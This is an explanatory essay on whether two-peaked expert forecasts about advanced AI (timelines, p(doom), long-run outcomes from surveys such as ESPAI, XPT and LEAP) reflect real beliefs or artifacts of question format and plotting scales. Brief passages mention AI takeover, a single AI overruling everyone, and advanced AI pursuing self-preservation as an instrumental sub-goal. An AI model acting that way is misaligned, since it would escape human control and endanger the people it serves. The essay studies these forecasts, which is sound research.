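# Two-peaked expert forecasts about advanced AI: real beliefs or products of how the question is asked

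## What a two-peaked forecast is, and what would make it a real belief

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence are probabilities that people give to events that haven't happened yet, such as machines becoming able to do every human job or AI causing human extinction. Researchers have collected these probabilities from experts for about a decade, in surveys and forecasting tournaments, and the answers often look polarized. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) used a large survey of AI researchers to estimate the probability each of them gave to the automation of all occupations by 2080 and by 2100. He found one big cluster near zero and another near one.

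People also give single numbers, usually labelled "p(doom)", for their probability that AI ends in catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. By September 2026 such estimates had reached a mass audience. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described the alarm of millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far more. Two such figures may answer different questions, however. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, carries a warning that time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary between estimates.

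The same two-peaked chart can suggest two separate conclusions. Some readers conclude that experts have split into camps. The blog post *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* argues that small disagreements would add up to a single bell-shaped hump, so a strongly two-peaked poll on extinction suggests that people use "fundamentally different methods" to reach their estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) credits Field with identifying "two polarized camps", although Field's clusters are sets of opinions that tend to go together across 111 experts, not groups of experts at two probabilities. Other readers conclude that the future itself is all or nothing, with each forecaster expecting triumph or disaster and hardly anything between.

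### Spread within one forecaster and between forecasters

A probability forecast is a number from 0% to 100% for how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. When several outcomes are possible, the forecaster can divide the 100% among them, and the result is called a distribution. For dates, analysts usually draw a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each year. A mode, or peak, is a value with more probability than its neighbours. A distribution is bimodal, or two-peaked, when it has two peaks with a dip between them.

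The within-person distribution is how one forecaster spreads probability over the possible outcomes. The between-person distribution is the spread of different forecasters' answers to the same question. If 100 people each give an event a 50% chance, and in another group of 100 half say 0% and half say 100%, both groups average 50%. But only the second group disagrees, because everyone in the first is equally unsure.

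The arithmetic for a yes-or-no event is short. If p is one person's probability, that person's own uncertainty has a variance of p(1 − p), which comes to 0.25 at 50% and to zero at 0% or 100%. Disagreement is the variance of p across people. The two add up:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The total spread is 0.25 + 0 for the unanimous group and 0 + 0.25 for the divided group. Both groups therefore have the same total spread as well as the same average, and only the individual answers show which group is which.

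With three or more outcomes, a single person's distribution can have two peaks of its own. Suppose the outcomes are triumph, something middling and disaster, and 100 people each put 45% on triumph, 10% on the middle and 45% on disaster. Every one of them has a two-peaked forecast, and they agree perfectly. Now replace them with 50 optimists (90%, 10%, 0%) and 50 pessimists (0%, 10%, 90%). A bar chart of the averages looks exactly the same as before, although nobody in the room now expects both extremes. (Other ways of combining forecasts would treat the two rooms differently.)

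### Where the forecasts come from

Much of the evidence comes from three projects. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues answered online. Random subsets of them saw different wordings of the same question.

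The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI and other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute organized the tournament and led participants through four stages of forecasting and debate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that there were incentives for accurate predictions and for arguments that improved other people's predictions.

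The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. About once a month, it asks five or six questions of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The first three rounds included 339 experts, who were paid to take part and could win prizes for accuracy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

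LEAP can measure both kinds of spread because on many questions it asks each forecaster for a low, a middle and a high value. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's values, apply the addition rule above, and attribute 49% of the total variation to forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. But variance measures width, and a wide distribution need not have a dip in the middle. For example, when experts were asked what share of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter said more than 50% and another quarter said less than 10%. The other half of the panel gave answers in between, so those two figures alone don't show that the experts split into two camps.

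Individual forecasts in ESPAI can also be mistaken for two-peaked ones. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Most respondents are therefore not certain of either outcome, but their answers may still have a single peak in the middle, with thin tails that reach both extremes.

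### Belief and report

A survey records what people report about their views. To answer a question, each person has to turn their view into a number, a date or a ticked box, and an analyst then combines many such answers into a published chart. Elicitation is the procedure for getting probabilities from people. An artifact is a feature of the reported numbers that comes from the method and would disappear if an equally reasonable method were used.

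Peaks can arise at each step. Grace and colleagues asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with, for example, half the researcher effort or half the funding. They got many more answers of exactly 0% and exactly 100% than they expected, and suspected that respondents had misunderstood the question. These answers create peaks at the two ends of the scale, but probably few of the people who gave them literally believed them.

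The answer format also matters. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted ESPAI's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment for a Harvard audience, replacing the free-form number with seven boxes ranging from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Someone who thinks the risk is 4% would tick the same box as someone who thinks it is one in a million. The median answer was 5% in ESPAI and fell in the 40–60% box at Harvard, but it is unclear how much of that gap the boxes explain, because the respondents, the date and some of the wording also differed.

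Analysts can also change a forecast when they fit a curve to it. ESPAI respondents each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and earlier analysts drew a smooth curve near each person's three points. In one of the worse fits that Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve put it at 99.98%. The histograms for 2080 and 2100 also rely on fitted curves, because the survey never asked about those years.

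People may also report something other than what they think. Murphy and colleagues warn that participants have little time and may use a survey to express their preferences. LEAP addresses this by paying forecasters according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which they expect the best score when they report what they believe. ESPAI's payments did not depend on accuracy. Even LEAP's prizes can provide little incentive on a question that nobody will be able to settle for decades.

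### Tests for a real belief

If a peak reflects belief, it should also appear when the question is asked in another reasonable format. Random assignment makes this easy to check because two random halves of a large sample hold about the same beliefs. If their answers differ, the question is the likely cause. Adamczewski's two clusters appear when ESPAI respondents are asked about automating every occupation, but he finds no strongly two-peaked histogram for any year when they are asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply, which counts against the clusters reflecting belief. However, Grace and colleagues caution that how tasks relate to occupations is debatable, and that the two sets of questions differ in more than the use of "task" or "occupation", so some respondents may have had different events in mind.

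The word "reasonable" matters too. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that a question needs response options fine enough for the distinctions people want to make, often far below 1%. If a form has only seven boxes, we can't tell whether the people in the lowest box are one group or several.

A belief should also fit the person's other answers. ESPAI allows a rough check, because respondents who judged the long-run outcomes also answered one of three direct questions about extinction. The median was 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That looks consistent. The means look less so, at 9% for the extremely bad outcomes against 14% to 19% for extinction or disempowerment. "Extremely bad" ought to cover extinction and more besides, and that question even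 told respondents to assume that machines will one day outdo humans at every task. It should have drawn the higher number. (These are group figures. A proper test would compare each person's two answers.)

A real belief should also last through argument and over time. The XPT is the hardest test of this so far. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. The views were firm, but this doesn't show that participants had weighed the arguments well. The researchers find the result puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as an ideal reasoner would, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation on questions where no embarrassing feedback was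 due. Some participants, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, blamed the format, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. The views may have stayed firm partly because participants never really engaged with each other's arguments.

LEAP has begun to supply evidence on how stable forecasts are over time. In the spring of 2026 it repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will matter to society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 is a technology of the century and 10 is something like the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. That is a generous allowance, since one point separates a technology of the decade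 from one of the century. Over the same months, the share of experts whose modal forecast (the level to which a person gives the highest probability) was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, so a histogram of modes can change shape even when most participants move by a point or less.

Nine months of AI news should shift any belief that responds to evidence. Movement without a reason counts against a belief. This is the "excessive volatility" that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want better methods to reduce.

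### Whether there is a belief to find

These tests assume that people have a probability in mind before anyone asks, which may be false. People who have never thought about human extinction by 2100 can still fill in the form, and may form an answer on the spot from whatever the question supplies, such as the example figures, the boxes, or the order of the items. If so, the survey helps create the belief it is supposed to measure, and there is no earlier number for their answer to distort.

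In the comments on the XPT announcement, a reader who had noticed that the question's format greatly changed the public's risk estimates asked whether the experts' high numbers were also a product of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figures one sees. An institute employee, speaking personally, answered that most of the experts already had considered views, so the format would affect them less. The reader replied that the effect could still be large.

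The employee's answer is plausible for people who sign up for months of debate about existential risk, but less so for AI researchers in general. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem itself. The Harvard survey gives some idea of how people may respond as they learn more. After about an hour of talk and questions, 60% of those who had known little about the subject moved to a higher box, while eight of the ten self-described experts stayed in the same one. The newcomers may still have been forming a view, or they may have had one and changed it after hearing a good argument. The audience was also sympathetic, having come to hear one of the study's two authors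 argue that AI is dangerous.

Despite the objection, "real belief" still makes sense if it means a settled disposition rather than a stored number. Someone with such a belief gives answers in the same range however a fair question is asked, answers related questions consistently, and changes those answers in response to new information. These beliefs can be more or less precise. Someone who says 1% when asked one way and one in 10,000 when asked another may firmly believe that extinction is unlikely but have no belief about how unlikely. A cluster of such people near zero is a real group of doubters, but its exact position is an artifact of the question. Someone who says 5% or 95% depending on how the question is asked has no settled belief even about whether extinction is likely, and should not count toward either peak.

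## Whether individual forecasters expect extremes and little in between

A forecaster who belongs to neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic camp can still hold a two-peaked belief. Such a person gives substantial probability to both very good and very bad outcomes from advanced AI, and little to anything in between. There is a serious argument for thinking this way, and some surveys are detailed enough to check how many people do.

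### The argument for an all-or-nothing future

Pešut, in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, sketches the version common on the online forum LessWrong. Fairly soon, someone builds an incredibly powerful AI. If people have by then solved the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, the result is close to utopia. If they haven't, everyone dies. A chart of how much value the future holds would then have one peak near 0% and another near 100%. Pešut calls this story extremely simplified and doesn't attribute it to any particular thinker. It has four steps:

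1. AI far more capable than people arrives, without a long period in which weaker AI changes the world first.
2. People either control this AI or they don't.
3. Control leads to a very good world, and its absence to ruin.
4. Anything in between is temporary.

A sharply two-peaked forecast needs all four steps to hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the full argument only a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The other 59% is for futures the argument doesn't cover, some of which may also be superb or terrible, though they need not be.

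Pešut doubts that advanced AI will arrive suddenly. He expects weaker AIs to transform the world before any AI can permanently disempower humanity, and he expects those changes to make people more resilient on average. He also expects AI abilities to stay uneven, with AI mathematicians and scientists that far outdo humans in their own fields but not elsewhere.

AI researchers also seem to lean toward gradual change, though only slightly. The typical researcher expects an enormous change that takes decades. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI), AI Impacts told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance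 within thirty years. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians over the same periods were 10% and 60%.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on these results, Zvi Mowshowitz finds such answers absurd. He argues that if a machine built quite differently from a human brain can do literally everything better than people, it is already vastly better, so the wait is zero years. Uneven abilities support his argument, because an AI that improves unevenly will be far ahead of people at most tasks by the time it overtakes them at the last one. Progress toward HLMI could therefore be as gradual as Pešut expects, even if HLMI is as overwhelming as Mowshowitz says once it is reached.

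The either-or view of control makes most sense if a single AI can overrule everyone else. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) calls this the singleton scenario and says it requires an AI that not only thinks better and reacts faster than its rivals but can also predict the whole open system around it, including disturbances from the environment. If no AI can do that, many AIs, companies and governments may go on sharing power, and control becomes a matter of degree. Pešut expects a compromise of this kind among many parties, including individual humans, and thinks trading with AIs will be much easier than people often suppose. People would still need something to offer, however. They might find work where their disadvantage against machines is smallest, but nothing guarantees that it would pay enough to live on.

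Control doesn't guarantee a very good world either. An AI that obeys its owners will also obey bad owners, and *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose scenarios concentrate on AI takeover, acknowledges that accidents and deliberate misuse could also lead to disaster. Pešut, whose worry is milder, thinks alignment may well be relatively easy, but that humanity is somewhat unlikely to then pursue something as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. People might use obedient AI for fairly ordinary things. How that future scores on a scale of value depends on what 100% means. If it means the best future physically possible, a rich and peaceful version of today's world might score close to zero, and a forecaster who expects it would appear to be predicting disaster.

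Whether a middle state lasts depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose humans and AIs share power, and each year there is a 1% chance that the world moves permanently into triumph or ruin. The chance that it is still in the middle in 2100, 74 years from now, is 48% (0.99⁷⁴). After 500 years it is below 1%. A forecaster who expects only extremes in the long run can therefore still give the middle almost half the probability in 2100. The annual risk could also fall as people learn to live with AI. If it started at 1% and halved every decade, there would be about an 82% chance that the world never reaches either extreme.

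Mowshowitz approves of very uncertain forecasts, but thinks that expecting a middling outcome from HLMI "makes little sense". He writes that it may go great or end everything worthwhile, but "what it absolutely will not be is meh". He can think of one neutral story, in which the group that builds HLMI uses it only to stop anyone else from building one and otherwise leaves the world alone. His argument is strong against anyone who expects AI that can do everything to change very little, but weaker against someone who expects huge gains and huge losses that roughly cancel, such as cures for most diseases in a world of entrenched dictatorships.

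### "Within years or much later"

People make a similar argument about dates, saying that very capable AI will arrive either within a few years or much later. They attribute recent progress largely to training AI with more and more computing power. If the computing power behind the largest models grows fourfold a year, five more years of growth would require about 1,000 times as much, and at some point money, electricity and chip factories run short. The chance of a breakthrough in any given year is therefore high while the growth lasts and much lower afterward.

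Some numbers show what shape this gives. Let the chance be 10% a year for five years, if the breakthrough hasn't already happened, and 2% a year after that. The chance that the breakthrough comes in the first year is 10%, in the fifth 6.6%, in the sixth 1.2%, and it keeps shrinking from there. That is one early peak with a long tail. But suppose someone sorts the same forecast into three periods:

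| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 41% |
| 6 to 10 years | 6% |
| Later or never | 53% |

Now it has two peaks, because the last row has no end date and collects everything left over. For a real second peak, the yearly chance would have to rise again at some later time, for example because researchers are likely to find a new approach in the 2050s. Limits on computing power give no reason to expect that. (The argument also fails if better algorithms, or AI that does AI research, can make up for the missing computing power.)

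LEAP's forecasts from the spring of 2026 don't show a gap in the middle. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI roughly as affordable AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement happens before 2100. If it does, the experts' median forecasts give a 25% chance that it happens before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065.

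The group's forecast puts the most probability per year around its median year, where a forecast of "soon or much later" would put almost none. The quarter of the probability just before the median covers 11 years and the quarter just after it covers 15, while the last quarter covers 35. These figures are group medians, however, and could hide gaps in individual forecasts if the gaps fall in different decades. The question also covered "much later" separately, with the 20% probability for after 2100 or never.

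### What AI researchers expect in the long run

The ESPAI question on how HLMI will affect humanity in the long run is the most direct test of the all-or-nothing view. Respondents divided 100% among five kinds of outcome. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the averages for 2022, when 559 people answered. The question received 2,704 answers in 2023.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
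|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 14% | 9% | 5% |

In both years the average forecast has one peak, at "on balance good", and no dip in the middle. The three middle outcomes together received 61% in 2022 and 68% in 2023. If the all-or-nothing view were right, they would have received almost no probability. Part of this evenness may come from the question format, since people who divide 100% among five options tend to shift their answers toward 20% for each.

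Averages can hide how individuals answered, as the two rooms in the previous section showed. The 64% who gave some weight to both extremes in 2023 include anyone who put even 1% on each. Grace and colleagues also report a stricter measure: among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to the extremely good one.

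Large weights at both ends are much rarer. In an earlier version of their paper, Grace and colleagues note that only one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a 25% chance or more. So at most a tenth of the researchers who answered in 2023 could have held a forecast like 45% triumph, 10% middling and 45% disaster. Many of that tenth probably didn't, because some of them were pessimists who expected little good. A milder two-peaked forecast, with say 15% on disaster and less than that on "on balance bad", could be more common.

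In AI Impacts' surveys, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least an even chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. AI Impacts had invited researchers from four more publication venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original venues had opinions very similar to everyone else's.

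Many respondents may not have thought the question through. Mowshowitz suspects that they pictured life after HLMI as more or less normal, and that some chose neutral answers to seem moderate. There is some support for this, since only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, and those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If thinking about the subject moves people's forecasts toward the extremes, then some of the probability placed on middling outcomes reflects inattention. But people who are already worried also have more reason to think about the risks, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

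The answer labels could also hide some forecasts of triumph or disaster. Human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, but "rapid growth in human flourishing" is a long way from utopia. Someone who expects either extinction or a splendid future with serious flaws might put the probability of the splendid future under "on balance good", which would make their answer look more moderate than their belief. But the labels can't easily explain the 39% that respondents on average gave to neutral and mildly bad outcomes in 2023.

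### The size of AI's impact

LEAP's question about how much AI will matter by 2040 uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are an example of level 7, electricity of level 8, agriculture of level 9 and the rise of humans of level 10. In the spring of 2026 experts on average put a 35% probability on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 and below. Superforecasters gave almost the same answer, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

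These forecasts have a single peak, and it has moved upward. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Of all these participants, 74% stayed within one level of their old forecast, 15% moved up by more than that, and 11% moved down by more than that. The superforecasters' most common top choice also changed, from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

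A forecast with a single peak on the Richter scale can still have two peaks in value, because the scale measures how large the impact is but not whether it is good or bad. If value ran from −10 for extinction to +10 for the best possible future, the Richter level would be the number without its sign. A forecaster who puts 50% on −10 and 50% on +10 would therefore show a single spike at level 10, as would someone who is certain of the best possible future.

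The scale can still test one part of the all-or-nothing argument, since human extinction and utopia would both surely belong at level 10. Experts give that level an average probability of 11% by 2040, which is the most they could be giving to extinction and utopia combined. They give three times that probability to an impact like electricity's. This doesn't refute the argument for later dates. The same experts put the median arrival of AGI in 2050, so many of them may think the decisive events won't have happened by 2040.

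### Forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves

Researchers can see more of what is inside one person's forecast by asking what would happen if AI progress were slow, and again if it were rapid. For a yes-or-no event, these answers combine into an overall probability:

P(event) = P(rapid) × P(event if rapid) + P(not rapid) × P(event if not rapid)

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports such forecasts for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

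| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a forecaster shares the figures for 2100, gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, treats all other outcomes as slow progress. Their overall probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. More than half of that comes from a scenario they consider unlikely. Another forecaster might say 3.6% because they think the speed of progress makes no difference. Both would give the same answer to an ordinary survey question despite having quite different views of the future.

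*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a wave of questions in which the institute also asked about benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, compared with 79 now. The median forecast for annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. The median forecasts therefore include much longer lives in the same scenario that has five times the risk of catastrophe. This fits the all-or-nothing argument, but only in a mild form. Even with rapid progress, the median expert gave a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe of that size this century, and the panel expected a future far from utopia. Its median forecasts for how people around the world rate their lives, on a scale from 0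 to 10, barely rose from today's 5.44 in any scenario.

The panel also gave high probabilities to harms well short of catastrophe when asked about them specifically. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. These outcomes are bad, and some could be very bad, but they fall between triumph and extinction.

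Forecasts of economic growth are an example of overlapping scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked for the probability of each scenario and for forecasts overall and under each one. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Their median forecast for annual American growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% overall and 3.5% under rapid progress.

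If the forecasts for two scenarios are bell curves of the same width, the combined forecast has two peaks only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical range ran from 1.0% growth (a one-in-ten chance of less) to 7.0% (a one-in-ten chance of more). For a bell curve, that means a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the centers would have to be more than 4.6 points apart, but they are only a little over one point apart. AI experts expected a bigger effect, with 3.0% growth overall and 5.3% in the rapid scenario, but their range was also wider.

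The economists explained in writing why even very capable AI might not change growth much. They most often cited slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will exist. So even if the experts all knew that rapid progress was coming, their growth forecasts would still vary widely.

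The labor forecasts can look like they have a second peak because of how they are charted. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, they found about a 14% chance that the labor force participation rate would be below 45% (it is 62% today). Their chart groups every rate from 0% to 45% into a single marker at the edge. The marker reflects real fears of mass withdrawal from work, but the forecasters never said they expected a cluster at any point in that range.

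## How the scale on which probabilities are plotted makes or removes peaks

On an ordinary chart, the step from 0% to 1% is as wide as the step from 50% to 51%. Hardly anyone distinguishes 50% from 51%, but the range from 0% to 1% includes chances as different as one in a hundred, one in a million and one in a trillion. If many answers lie close to 0% or 100%, an ordinary chart squeezes them into tall bars at the edges. A chart that spreads them out may show the same answers as a single hump.

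### Log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
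| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

Multiplying the odds by ten always adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Log-odds fall without limit as the probability approaches 0% and rise without limit as it approaches 100%. The range from 49.5% to 50.5% covers 0.04 units of log-odds. The range from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is equally wide in percentage points, covers 1.1 units, almost 28 times as much.

Now suppose that a group's answers form a normal distribution (a bell curve) in log-odds, with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of people between two answers has to be the same on both scales. The density in p is therefore the bell curve multiplied by the rate at which log-odds change with p, which is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), or 1/(p(1 − p)):

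f(p) = [1/(s√(2π))] × [1/(p(1 − p))] × exp(−(ln(p/(1 − p)) − m)² / (2s²))

Statisticians call this the logit-normal distribution. The extra factor 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 4 at p = 50%, about 101 at 1% or 99%, and about 1,001 at 0.1% or 99.9%. This factor raises the curve near 0% and 100%, while the bell curve concentrates answers toward the middle. The number of peaks depends on which effect is stronger.

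Frederic and Lad, in *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution*, give the condition, which they credit to a 1949 paper by the statistician N. L. Johnson. The density is level wherever

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s²(2p − 1) + m

This equation has either one solution, which is a single peak, or three, which are two peaks and the dip between them. When m = 0, p = 50% is always a solution. There, the left side of the equation has a slope of 4, and the right side, a straight line, has a slope of 2s². The left side gets steeper toward 0% and 100%, so if the line's slope is 4 or less, the two sides meet only at 50%. If the line is steeper, the left side starts out below it as p rises from 50% but later crosses it, and by symmetry the two sides also cross below 50%. So when m = 0, there are two peaks exactly when 2s² > 4, or s² > 2.

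A bell curve centered on 50% has two peaks when plotted in percent if s² is greater than 2. That isn't much spread, since at s² = 2 about two-thirds of the answers lie between 20% and 80%. At s = 2, the peaks are near 2% and 98%. A group whose center is further from 50% needs more spread to produce two peaks. If its middle answer is 8%, it needs an s of about 2.4.

Near the threshold, the number of peaks depends on details of the log-odds distribution's shape that no survey could detect. The standard logistic distribution looks much like a bell curve, and *Logistic regression models* (2025) approximates it with one of the same variance (π²/3, or about 3.3). The paper also explains that log-odds that follow the logistic distribution give probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. But log-odds that follow the approximating bell curve give probabilities with peaks near 5% and 95%, each about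 40% higher than the dip between them.

Adamczewski found two clusters in forecasts about automating occupations but not in forecasts about automating tasks. A moderate difference in spread could explain this by putting one set of answers above the threshold and the other below it.

### The online poll on extinction

The online poll behind *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* had many answers at both ends and fewer in the middle. The post interprets this as a sign that people use different methods.

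A reader replied that the poll doesn't show two peaks. In log-odds, the two middle categories cover limited ranges, while the two end categories have no outer limit. If people differ widely, much of a single hump will fall into the end categories. The reader found the results consistent with a bell curve in log-odds with a mean of −2.5 (a probability of about 8%) and a standard deviation of 5.

The effect is easy to reproduce with cut-offs at 10%, 50% and 90%. These are illustrative and are not the poll's own cut-offs.

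| Category | Range in log-odds | Share of the hump |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | below −2.2 | 52% |
| 10% to 50% | −2.2 to 0 | 17% |
| 50% to 90% | 0 to 2.2 | 13% |
| Above 90% | above 2.2 | 17% |

A bar chart of these shares dips in the third category and rises again in the fourth, although the underlying curve has only one peak. With cut-offs at 1%, 50% and 99%, the same curve would give shares of 34%, 35%, 23% and 8%, and the peak near certainty would disappear.

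The reply shows that two tall bars don't have to mean two kinds of people, but it doesn't show that there is only one kind. Four shares that add up to 100% contain only three numbers that can vary freely, and a bell curve has two adjustable ones, so the curve was likely to fit fairly well however many kinds there are. A model with one group of doubters and another of pessimists could also match the four bars.

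The post's premise that small disagreements produce a bell curve also needs the right scale. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, is a sum in log-odds:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

Each piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Multiplying the odds adds to the log-odds, so forecasts from people who weigh many pieces of evidence slightly differently will tend to form a bell curve in log-odds. The same forecasts may form two peaks when plotted in percent.

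But a standard deviation of 5 is a lot of disagreement. One standard deviation multiplies the odds by 148, so about two-thirds of the group would lie between one chance in 1,800 and 92%. If the disagreement came from 25 independent considerations, people would have to differ on each by a standard deviation of 1, a factor of 2.7 in the odds. With four considerations, the factor would be 12. The differences could be much smaller if they all ran in the same direction, since 25 differences of 0.2 each, or 22% in the odds, also add up to 5. Someone who distrusts speculative arguments in general might discount all 25 a little. That would be a difference in method of the kind suggested in the post, and it could still produce a single peak.

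Frederic and Lad give another reason not to treat a wide hump as harmless. They point out that assuming a logit-normal distribution with a very large variance amounts to a strong claim that the proportion is close to 0 or 1. Statisticians who know little about a proportion often make this assumption, believing that it commits them to nothing. Likewise, if the reader's curve is right, about 70% of the poll's respondents gave answers below 10% or above 90%, and changing the scale does not reduce their disagreement.

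### The tournament answers on a logarithmic scale

The XPT is a better source than a poll with four answer options because participants typed in their own numbers. Using the tournament's public data, a blogger drew histograms of the individual answers on extinction caused by AI by 2100. The histograms use a base-ten logarithmic scale, on which each step is a factor of ten.

The median answer from the 88 superforecasters was 0.38%, so on a percentage scale about half of their answers form a clump that looks like zero. On a logarithmic scale those answers spread out, and the highest answer is about 100 billion times the lowest. Of the 29 AI experts, two gave answers far below everyone else's, and the other 27 were spread roughly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

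Neither description suggests two camps within a group. If the experts' answers were spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, a third would lie between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third between 10% and 100%. On an ordinary percentage scale, two-thirds of the same answers would fall in the lowest tenth of the chart, and the rest would trail off to the right.

The logarithmic scale also shows disagreement that a percent scale hides. The same experts' answers on extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude, yet in percent most of them are indistinguishable from zero. A percent scale can also hide a split between two groups. Suppose half of a panel answers around one in 10,000 and half around 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds within each half. A log-odds chart would show a wide gap between the halves, which are more than six standard deviations apart,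 but a histogram in steps of ten percentage points would put 89% of the panel in its first bar.

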